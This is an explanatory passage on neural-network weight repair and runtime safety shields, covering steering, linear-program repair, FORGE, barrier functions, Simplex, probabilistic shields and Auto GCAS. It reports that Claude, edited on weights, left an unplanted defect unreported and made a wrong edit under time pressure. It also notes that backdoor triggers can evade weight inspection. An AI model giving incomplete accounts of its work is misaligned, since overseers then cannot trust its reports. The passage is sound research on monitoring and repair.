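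Activation steering does something similar in a language model, but shifts many units together. An operator runs the model on two sets of texts chosen to differ in one respect, such as polite and rude replies, and averages a chosen layer's activations over each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $v$. While the model writes, added code replaces that layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model. The method has no guarantee like that of the self-correcting layer. If the two sets also differ in length or subject, $v$ includes those differences too. A large $\alpha$ can push the activations far outside their usual range and make the text repetitive or incoherent. An operator therefore has to compare steered and unsteered answers on ordinary tasks before choosing a strength.

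### Weight repair as a linear program

Some methods for changing weights can guarantee a network's output for chosen inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) turns the repair into a *linear program*, a problem of minimizing a quantity under conditions that contain no products or powers of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

One of their examples is a tiny network with one input $x$. For positive inputs, only two of its hidden units matter:

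$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, x - 1), \qquad \text{output} = b - a.$$

The network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0.

Weights are difficult to correct because a weight affects both how much a unit contributes and when it switches on. If we double the weight from $x$ to $b$, from 1 to 2, $b$ contributes more, but it also switches on at $x = 0.5$ instead of $x = 1$. In a large network, a small change to one layer can switch many later units on or off, and each switch changes how the output depends on the weights.

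Sotoudeh and Thakur run two copies of the network side by side. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The second calculates the output with those units on, and the repair changes only its weights. For a fixed input, the output then changes in proportion to any change in one layer's weights.

Let $d_1$ be the change to the weight from $x$ to $a$, $d_2$ the change to the weight from $x$ to $b$, and $d_3$ the change to the constant in $b$. The conditions are

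$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\,d_1 \le -0.8,$$
$$-0.2 \le -1 - 1.5\,d_1 + 1.5\,d_2 + d_3 \le 0.$$

The solution with the smallest total change, $|d_1| + |d_2| + |d_3|$, is $d_1 = 0.6$, $d_2 \approx 1.13$ and $d_3 = 0$. The repaired network returns −0.8 and −0.2, both just inside the limits.

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. For inputs near 1, the original network returned about −1, but the repaired network returns about −1.6 just below 1 and about −0.47 just above it. The repair created this jump because unit $b$ still switches on at 1 but now immediately adds more than 1 to the output.

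To rule out such surprises, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also repair a whole region of inputs. Suppose the output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The units still switch on and off at the same places, so the output consists of two straight lines, one from 0.5 to 1 and one from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays between two limits if both its ends do, so it's enough to check the outputs at 0.5, at 1 from each side, and at 1.5. A single change, $d_1 = -0.2$, satisfies all the conditions.

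If the linear program has a solution, it gives the smallest change to the layer's second copy that makes the network meet its specification on every listed input or region. If it has no solution, no change to that copy can work, and the repairer can try another layer. These guarantees hold for single inputs with all common activation functions, but for regions they require piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU.

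In practice, the regions have to be simple, because the number of straight pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs that can vary. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate the pieces for regions with one or two dimensions. In one of their examples, a network recognises 96.5 percent of handwritten digits but only 20 percent of foggy ones. A repair can cover every amount of fog on the line between a clear picture and its foggy version, but it guarantees nothing for another picture or for rain. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a two-dimensional slice leaves out most situations.

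Using two copies makes the repaired network larger but keeps the problem manageable. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Strichman, 2022) instead uses a general solver to search for new weights in an ordinary network that make a rule hold for every input in a region. This method works for networks with up to a few hundred weights and biases, whereas one ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

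### Repairing a language model's last layer

These methods need a specification of the right output, but a language model can continue a text in many acceptable ways. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, get around this by comparing possible continuations. They aim to repair toxic answers and answers that treat groups of people differently:

1. The model writes an answer one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. A separate classifier rates the toxicity of the answer so far, and FORGE notes where the rating first crosses a threshold.
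2. FORGE removes each of the last few tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the rating.
3. It tries the model's other likely tokens at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. It changes the weights so that the likeliest acceptable token beats the toxic ones.
5. The model writes the answer again. If the toxicity has risen, FORGE undoes the change.

One version of FORGE changes only the last layer, which multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a table of weights $W$. The lead of an acceptable token $j$ over a toxic token $t$ is

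$$(W_j - W_t) \cdot h,$$

where $W_j$ and $W_t$ are the rows of the table for the two tokens. For fixed activations, the lead changes in proportion to the weights, so an optimisation program can find a small change that guarantees it.

However, because the model uses the last layer for every token, the change may also alter an earlier token in the same answer, which would change the activations at the repaired position. The fifth step is therefore necessary despite the guarantee. It is lenient, because FORGE keeps a change that leaves the toxicity unchanged.

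Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on five openly available language models. It reduced bias and toxicity more than fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small set of examples, and did little damage to the models' general language ability. It also worked with only a handful of bad answers, too few for fine-tuning to work reliably. FORGE still relies on the classifier to identify toxic answers, so the classifier's mistakes can end up in the weights.

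### Retraining a controller from monitor reports

A monitor can supply the examples for a weight repair. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use it to repair a controller and its safety certificate together. The certificate is a second network, a *barrier function* $B$, which assigns a number to every state of the system. It has to meet three conditions:

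- $B \ge 0$ in every starting state;
- $B < 0$ in every unsafe state;
- $\dfrac{dB}{dt} + B \ge 0$ wherever $B \ge 0$.

The third condition lets $B$ fall as the system moves, but more and more slowly as $B$ approaches zero, so $B$ never becomes negative. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the system never reaches an unsafe state. A learned barrier function usually violates them somewhere, so it doesn't guarantee safety on its own.

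The monitor estimates the change in $B$ from successive states observed during a run, so it doesn't need equations for how the system moves. It flags states that are unsafe or where the certificate breaks a condition. It can therefore flag a drone flying fast towards a wall before the drone hits it. Yu and colleagues collect the flagged states from many runs and retrain both networks on them.

In their main test, the controller steers a simulated delivery drone among 1,024 others. The table compares the original controller with two ways of retraining it:

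| States used for retraining | Time outside unsafe states | Time with $B \ge 0$ | Time with the third condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | not measured | not measured |
| Unsafe states and certificate violations | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |

Time in unsafe states fell from 6.01 percent to 0.87 percent with the certificate and to 3.39 percent without it. The simpler monitor collected more states, 878 compared with 548, so the quality of the states seems to have mattered more than their number.

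The certificate still violated its third condition about 9 percent of the time, so it doesn't prove that the repaired controller is safe. Yu and colleagues say a repair could in principle make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time. Collecting the data is also slow, since the 1,000 monitored runs lasted two minutes each, or about 33 hours of flight in total. Some runs ended in unsafe states, so it makes sense to collect the data in a simulator.

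### What weight repairs break

You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. Some methods retrain the whole network, some change particular layers, and others change particular units. In the table, the second column is a share of the network's original errors, while the third is a share of all test images:

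| What the method changes | Errors corrected | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Particular units | 7.32% | 1.72% |

A repair can look better than it is when corrections are reported as a share of errors and regressions as a share of all images. A method called Editable Training corrected 36.49 percent of the errors and caused regressions on 12.39 percent of the images. The network was apparently wrong on about 34 percent of the images before the repair, so the method corrected about 12.6 percent of all images, and the gains and losses nearly cancel.

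A repair corrected more than 5 percent of the errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network. Ten of these 11 repairs retrained the whole network. A method called GenMuNN caused almost no regressions, but it corrected no errors on four of the five networks.

Regressions can also affect properties that an accuracy test doesn't measure. One method that changes particular layers increased the measured unfairness of a face classifier by 44 percent. In a study by You and colleagues, running the old and repaired networks together and combining their answers reduced such side effects, but required a second computation for every input.

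Larger networks were harder to repair. Apricot, which compares a network with versions trained on parts of the data, corrected more than 70 percent of the errors in the smallest network. It corrected less than 3 percent of the errors in a 69-layer network and lowered the accuracy of the largest network by more than 10 percent. Arachne, the search method that changes a few selected weights, corrected about 0.3 percent of the largest network's errors. Apricot took nearly 14 hours on the smallest network and more than nine days on another. The two methods that change particular layers took between 13 seconds and just over four minutes when they worked, but neither worked on the largest network.

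The electronics company Fujitsu tested whether a repair could avoid regressions altogether. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) used a search similar to Arachne's to repair a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They tried each of 66 settings ten times. For cars seen from the front or back, some settings caused no regressions, but those repairs corrected very few images, sometimes one or none. For partly hidden cars, they couldn't avoid regressions on individual images.

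Nakagawa and colleagues used a search that rated each candidate repair partly by the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct. When they doubled the number of these images from 500 to 1,000, regressions increased, because each one lowered the share by half as much and so counted less against a candidate. They also warn that a repair that causes no regressions on known images may still cause some on new ones.

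### A language model that edits weights

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tried a much more targeted repair. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and a written description of what the networks should do. With no data and no ability to run code, the model had to find any defect by reading the weights and then list the weights or biases to change.

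The networks decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or must go to a physicist. The decision is based on four rules, one of which sends a request to the physicist if its dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than any plan could achieve for that patient. Nusrat and Nusrat planted defects through the training data. For some networks, they made one rule apply only together with another, so the network never learned it separately. For others, they shifted the spinal cord threshold by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose.

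Claude found the defect in 16 of 18 faulty networks, and its edits removed all 16. Half of the edits changed three or fewer of the network's 433 values. To correct the shifted threshold, for example, Claude changed the biases of one to three units so that they switched on at the right point. Fourteen repairs caused no regressions among about 420,000 test requests. The other two caused 2 and 18 regressions, all of which sent acceptable requests to the physicist unnecessarily. When Nusrat and Nusrat tested each repair on about 20 million more requests, two of the fourteen caused one regression each.

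Fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests repaired all 18 networks in about three seconds each, with a median of three regressions, but it changed nearly every value in the network. The main advantage of Claude's repairs is that a physicist can check an edit of three values by hand. Claude's detection was less impressive, since simple statistics on the weights found 15 of the 16 defects, and comparing the networks' decisions with the written rules found all 18 in under a second.

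Edits that followed a wrong diagnosis did far more damage. When Claude ran out of time on one network, Nusrat and Nusrat asked for a final answer anyway. Claude named a rule that wasn't broken and edited a single value, which caused 1,181 regressions. In every one, the network sent a request to automated planning when a physicist should have seen it. In the same circumstances, Claude changed two values in a healthy network and caused 2,018 regressions.

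Some correct repairs also failed when the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format that often makes networks faster. Claude had written a few very large weights, and the calculations overflowed in this format. In most of the affected networks, every request then went to automated planning. A repair therefore has to pass its tests in the number format that the running system uses.

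### Errors that a local fix does not reach

A local fix can remove one defect completely and leave another untouched in the same network. Four early networks in the radiotherapy study had both a planted defect and one that nobody had planted. The unplanted defect made them send to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing body structure. Claude repaired the planted defect in all four networks but didn't report the other.

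Hidden triggers are especially hard to find. In three networks, requests with a missing structure were supposed to go to automated planning only if the volume to be treated fell within a narrow range. Claude found this trigger in one of them. Nusrat and Nusrat note that an attacker can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal.

A fix based on a few examples also generalizes poorly when the errors have little in common. Nakagawa and colleagues give this as one reason that errors on partly hidden cars were harder to repair, since the objects hiding the cars vary in size and position. Repairs also corrected fewer images when the kind of car image being repaired was rare in training but became common later. Such changes are typical of systems in use, where the errors that most need repair may involve the inputs the network has learned least about.

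## Blocking and replacing unsafe actions of a controller

When no one can repair a controller's weights in time, a separate component can replace the commands that would cause an accident. This leaves the faulty controller unchanged and works even when the defect is unknown.

### Backup controllers

An early design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, and a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to analyse. A decision module lets the advanced controller run and switches to the baseline controller when there is danger.

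To hand over control in time, the designers first work out the set of states from which the baseline controller is certain to keep the machine safe. At every step, the decision module checks whether the advanced controller's next command could take the machine out of this set. If so, it switches to the baseline controller while the machine is still inside the set. The advanced controller can be a neural network with thousands of weights, because the safety proof covers only the baseline controller, the decision module and the physics of the machine.

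*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes shields as a counterpart of Simplex. Like Simplex, a *shield* checks each proposed action, but it doesn't depend on one particular backup controller. It accounts for every action the machine could take, now and later, and corrects single actions instead of taking over control.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to verify in full, but a program can construct a small circuit, the shield, that enforces a few critical rules on the chip's outputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

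### Finding the states that are still safe

Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff. To keep it from going over the edge, the shield has to slow it down long before anything visibly goes wrong. Suppose the car is at distance $d$ from the edge and moves at speed $v$. In each step it can lower its speed by 1, hold it or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. The rule is that $d$ must stay above zero. A car that brakes in every step covers

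$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

before it stops, so it can stop in time if $v(v-1)/2$ is less than $d$.

For most machines, nobody has such a formula. A program can find the safe states anyway, if it has a model of how each action changes the state:

1. Start with the set $W_0$ of all states that obey the rule, here those with $d \ge 1$.
2. Remove every state in which all available actions could lead out of the set.
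3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more.

Each round computes

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k \,\}.$$

For a car with a top speed of 5, the table shows the smallest distance that remains in the set after each round:

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
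| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The state with speed 4 and distance 5 remains after the first round because braking takes the car to speed 3 and distance 2, which is not yet over the edge. But the first round removes the state with speed 3 and distance 2, so the second round removes the state with speed 4 and distance 5. A fifth round would change nothing, and the last column agrees with the formula.

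The shield now allows an action if it leads to a state in the final set. At distance 12 and speed 4, it makes these decisions:

| Action | Next speed | Next distance | Smallest safe distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | 9 | 4 | allowed |
| Hold speed | 4 | 8 | 7 | allowed |
| Accelerate | 5 | 7 | 11 | blocked |

At distance 7 and the same speed, braking is the only safe action left. It takes the car to distance 4 at speed 3, which is just enough room to stop. Holding speed would take the car to distance 3, where it could no longer stop in time.

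A Simplex system may have to act earlier than a shield. Suppose its baseline controller brakes only in every second step, for the passengers' comfort. From speed 4, the car then needs a distance of $3+3+2+2+1+1 = 12$ to stop, twice as much as with full braking. At distance 12 it would already be too late to switch to the baseline controller, while the shield still allows the car to hold its speed.

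### When the surroundings can vary

The car responds to each action in exactly one way. Alshiekh and colleagues allow for several possible responses to an action by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The shield must be able to win against any behavior of the environment that the model allows.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second and, while the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The rule and the model give a game with 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would fill a tank holding 94 litres to its limit.

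Every state in the final set has at least one action that the shield allows, and every allowed action leads back into the set, so the system never breaks the rule. The shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the environment could then force a violation, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. It resembles the transparency that Ligatti and colleagues require of edit automata.

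The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. A shield for the car needs the distance and the speed but not the destination or the controller's weights. Even so, each additional quantity multiplies the number of states, which is also why the original ACAS Xu table was so large.

### Offering a list or replacing an action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of the safe actions before it chooses. The car's controller would receive "brake, hold speed" at distance 12 and "brake" at distance 7. The controller must be able to restrict its choice to the list.

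A *post-posed* shield checks each action the controller chooses, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. It works with a finished controller that cannot be changed, so it is the more useful form for repair. However, the shield may choose a poor substitute. When the car's controller chooses to accelerate at distance 12, braking and holding speed are both safe, and the shield has no information about which suits the journey better. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the controller supply a ranking of actions. If it ranks accelerating first, holding speed second and braking third, the shield picks holding speed, the first safe action in the ranking.

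If a post-posed shield is active during training, the controller can learn to rely on it. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the controller receives the reward, the controller has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Penalizing the proposal discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the controller will stop. With or without a penalty, the shield has to stay on after training.

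### Correcting a traffic light

Some controllers must produce an output at every step, so a shield can neither halt them nor hold their actions back until more is known. Bloem and colleagues use the traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The shield enforces three rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

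Suppose the controller breaks the third rule by switching green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield could keep the farm road green or show red to both roads. Red for both is better because either road may have green in the next step, so the shield can then follow the controller again, whatever the controller does.

The shield must also infer the controller's intended output. Bloem and colleagues assume that it was one of the permitted outputs, so their shield tracks every state these could lead to. It counts a second violation only when the next output is not permitted in any of those states. The shield may deviate from the controller for at most $k$ steps after a violation. If the controller violates a rule again during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs.

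For the traffic lights, $k = 1$ was enough, and the program constructed the shield in a fraction of a second. The shield had 5 memory elements and 41 logic gates. Larger sets of rules are harder, since in the worst case construction time grows exponentially with the number of states needed to describe them.

### Limiting the risk of each action

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, that may rule out nearly every action. In one test by Heck and colleagues, a robot had to pass a pit in a corridor with slippery cells. The classical shield allowed only 2 percent of the actions that a reward-seeking controller proposed.

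*Probabilistic shields* accept a small risk. They use a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; r(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$, and $r(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any later behaviour can achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows those with the lowest risk.

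Pranger and Könighofer tested such shields in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning, to which they added slippery tiles and moving opponents. In the first test, the controller had to reach a goal beside lava on tiles where it slipped with a probability of 0.1. They trained it without a shield and with shields whose thresholds were 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the controller kept its distance from the lava, fell in only a few times, and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded controller eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

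In the second test, an opponent tried to catch the controller. The shield was designed on the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the controller, and it allowed no risk. With the shield, the controller quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided being caught. Without it, the controller never learned to evade the opponent, and its rewards stayed low.

These are averages over five training runs in favourable conditions. The software generated each shield's model from the grid world, so the model was correct by construction. The method also stores every state separately, which limits it to small problems.

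### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a safe action or one that causes an accident with probability 0.1. In the last stage, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable.

Suppose the limit is 0.2. A risky action in the first stage, followed by the safest possible behaviour, has a total risk of

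$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19,$$

so the shield allows it. If the controller reaches the second stage, the same calculation again gives 0.19, and the shield allows the risky action there too. But a controller that takes both has an accident with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

Each calculation assumes that the controller will behave as safely as possible from then on, and the controller never does.

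Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this type can solve the problem completely, even by keeping a running total. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot left or right, and on each side it can choose between a safe action and one that always causes an accident. The probability of an accident must not exceed 0.5. A controller that takes the dangerous action on only one side meets this limit, but one that takes it on both sides always has an accident. When the controller proposes the dangerous action on the left, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable controller, but allowing it on both sides fails to enforce the limit.

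Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that meet the limit but may block some acceptable behaviour. One of them, the online shield, begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the other actions the controller proposed and adds one if the total risk stays within the limit even when the controller uses every action the shield allows. It must not add actions during a run, because in the coin example it would then permit the dangerous action on whichever side the robot happened to be.

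The table shows results for a controller that pursues reward and ignores safety. The per-action shield limits how much risk any single action may add:

| Task and limit | Shield | Probability of a violation | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | None | 47.9% | all |
| | Classical | 0% | 77.1% |
| | Per action | 47.9% | practically all |
| | Online | 1.0% | 79.0% |
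| Slippery corridor, 20% | None | 12.5% | all |
| | Classical | 0% | 2.0% |
| | Per action | 12.5% | 73.5% |
| | Online | 12.5% | 93.6% |

In the power-management task, the per-action shield did not help, although violations were almost 50 times as frequent as the limit allowed. The online shield met the limit but allowed barely more actions than the classical shield. Its advantage was much greater in the corridor, where the controller already met the limit without a shield. The online shield was also fast enough for many controllers. Even on the slowest task, it handled about 700 decisions per second, including the simulation.

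### Shields for uncertain probabilities

All these calculations depend on accurate probabilities, which designers usually have to estimate from data. Suppose a robot has taken an action ten times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the chance of slipping is zero, and a shield that uses it would treat the action as perfectly safe. But the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval is 31 percent. After 1,000 trials without a slip, it falls to 0.4 percent.

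*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the shield such probability ranges instead of single estimates. This *robust shield* assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges. If the ranges contain the true values, the shield keeps the risk of the whole run below the limit.

It does so with a budget of permitted risk. At each step, the controller proposes an action and specifies how much of the budget to reserve for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal only if the average of these amounts, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the current budget. In the coin example, a controller with a budget of 0.5 could reserve 1 for the left and 0 for the right. The shield would then allow the dangerous action on the left and block it on the right. This avoids the dilemma in the proof by Heck and colleagues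 because the controller has to commit to these amounts before the toss.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with a shield built from single estimates. They used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields met the safety limit in the tests. The other shield often failed to meet it when samples were few, although the controller frequently earned good rewards. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, however, so small violations of the limit could have gone undetected.

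The robust shields were too cautious at first and lowered rewards until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could exist.

### Learning the probabilities during operation

Collecting thousands of samples beforehand means trying dangerous actions without a shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead let the shield and the controller learn together. Their *adaptive shield* starts with very wide ranges, counts what happens after each action, and recalculates the permitted actions every 1,000 runs. The designers must already know which next states are possible, but they don't need to know how likely each one is.

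An overcautious shield can stop itself from learning. If it blocks an action because little is known about that action, the controller never tries it and the uncertainty remains. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller choose a random action 5 percent of the time, even if the shield would have blocked it, so the shield doesn't fully protect the machine during learning.

In one test, the controller earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, which it must not fall into. Without a shield, 99.2 percent of the final controller's runs were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, about 4 percent were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield that had the exact probabilities, 4.5 percent were unsafe and the average reward was 19.86. More than half of the lost reward was therefore due to uncertainty about the model rather than to the safety rule.

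Results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. The table includes a second test, in which the controller chooses between two roads and then follows one of them for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into danger:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity well: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Two roads: unsafe runs | Two roads: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
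| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0% | 5.12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0% | 5.12 |

On the two roads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6, because the shield erred at the fork and could not correct the error afterward.

Greater caution did not always make the controller safer. In a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3 percent of runs with the adaptive shield were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5 percent. The controller had found a mediocre route early on and used it often, so the ranges there became narrow. The route therefore appeared safer than better ones the controller had hardly explored, and the shield kept the controller on it.

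In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) shrink a set of states in a similar way to the car example, but with probabilities estimated from data. They keep a state only if the machine can stay in the current set for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. They point out that the statistical guarantee applies to a set chosen beforehand, so a set found and confirmed with the same data is only a candidate and needs a separate check.

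### A condition for continuous systems

Position and speed vary continuously, so a program can't go through all the states one by one unless it divides them into cells. A *control barrier function* $h$ avoids this. Like the barrier function with which Yu and colleagues retrained a drone's controller, it is negative in every unsafe state and may fall only slowly near zero. Their monitor recorded where this second condition failed, whereas a filter enforces it on every command. If a command $u$ makes the state $x$ change at the rate $f(x,u)$, the filter accepts the command only if

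$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and the left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. If a command fails the test, the filter looks for the nearest command that passes.

Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, and let $h$ be its distance from a wall. Under the condition, its speed towards the wall must not exceed $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away.

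The filter works only if every safe state has a command that satisfies the condition and that the machine can carry out. A function $h$ that uses only distance doesn't meet this requirement for a heavy car, which may be 2 metres from the wall and moving too fast to stop. The function must also include speed, and finding a suitable one is often the hardest part.

### Runtime assurance in fighter aircraft

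Engineers call the use of such protective components *runtime assurance*. Its clearest success in practice is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It protects against pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they lose consciousness or concentrate on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16 to such crashes.

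The arrangement is much like Simplex, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. It starts a recovery at the last instant, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up. The recovery doesn't depend on why the pilot has not reacted.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force branch responsible for fighters, reports that the tests completed in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the trials were independent, this suggests a failure rate below about 0.2 percent under similar conditions. The Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in September 2014, and the programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had saved two pilots' lives within four months. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it,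 and in May the number of confirmed saves reached four.

Several of the pilots Auto GCAS saved had passed out. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports two more such cases, in January and July 2020. Defence Blog quotes an older count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, of ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. The system has been in service on the F-35 since 2019, and Weber writes that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of these jets.

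These numbers are good evidence that the recovery works, since an unconscious pilot close to the ground would almost certainly have died. They don't measure how often the system takes over when it shouldn't, because the 1,670 recoveries were deliberate tests and the count of saved aircraft excludes unwanted pull-ups. An unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or startle a pilot flying low on purpose. The system keeps these rare by waiting until the last instant, when an alert pilot will normally have turned away already. The pilot can also override the system.

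Auto GCAS has an easier task than most shields because the ground doesn't move, engineers have an accurate model of the aircraft, and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response. A system that avoids other aircraft must also allow for how they might turn or climb in response. The same team has developed an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS, so that each decision accounts for both hazards.

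### What defeats a shield

A shield's guarantee holds only while the machine behaves as its model predicts. Suppose an icy road makes the car's brakes lower its speed only in every second step. From speed 4, the car now needs a distance of 12 to stop. At distance 14 it can still stop in time if it brakes at once, but a shield computed for a dry road also lets it hold its speed. If it does, it is at distance 10 in the next step and can no longer stop in time.

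A shield can detect some of these mistakes. If the car brakes at speed 4 and is still at speed 4 one step later, the model is wrong, because it doesn't allow this result. The shields built by Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee nothing from that point on. An operator could use the mismatch as an alarm and switch to a more cautious model. In the example, though, nobody can tell that the brakes are weak until the car tries to brake.

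Wrong measurements do the same damage even if the model is perfect. Suppose the car is at distance 7 and speed 4, where only braking is safe, but the sensor reports a distance of 12. The shield correctly calculates that holding speed would be safe at distance 12 and allows it. This takes the car to distance 3. Even if the sensor works again in the next step, full braking still moves the car forward by 3, and it goes over the edge. Perception monitors can catch some bad readings, but many wrong outputs look normal and go undetected.

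A safety margin helps if the designers know how large the error can be. If the sensor is never off by more than 5, the shield can subtract 5 from each reading. It then treats a reading of 12 as 7 and allows only braking. As a result, the car also brakes when the reading is correct and holding its speed would have been safe.

Sometimes a shield has no safe action left because someone switched it on too late, an earlier error has already taken the machine out of the safe set, or something unforeseen has occurred. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then picks the least risky action, and that of Brorholt and colleagues allows any action nearly as safe as the best one. These fallbacks are sensible, but the original limit no longer applies. With the most cautious estimates, the adaptive shield had no safe action most of the time during its first 1,000 runs, because every action still seemed too dangerous.

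A shield can also make the machine safe but nearly useless. The classical shield in the slippery corridor blocked 98 percent of the actions the controller proposed, although the controller already met the 20 percent limit. Replacing actions may also lead the controller into situations it never encountered in training, where its next proposals are worse. These shields enforce only safety properties, not completion of the task, so a car could satisfy them by stopping well before the cliff and never moving again.

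## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

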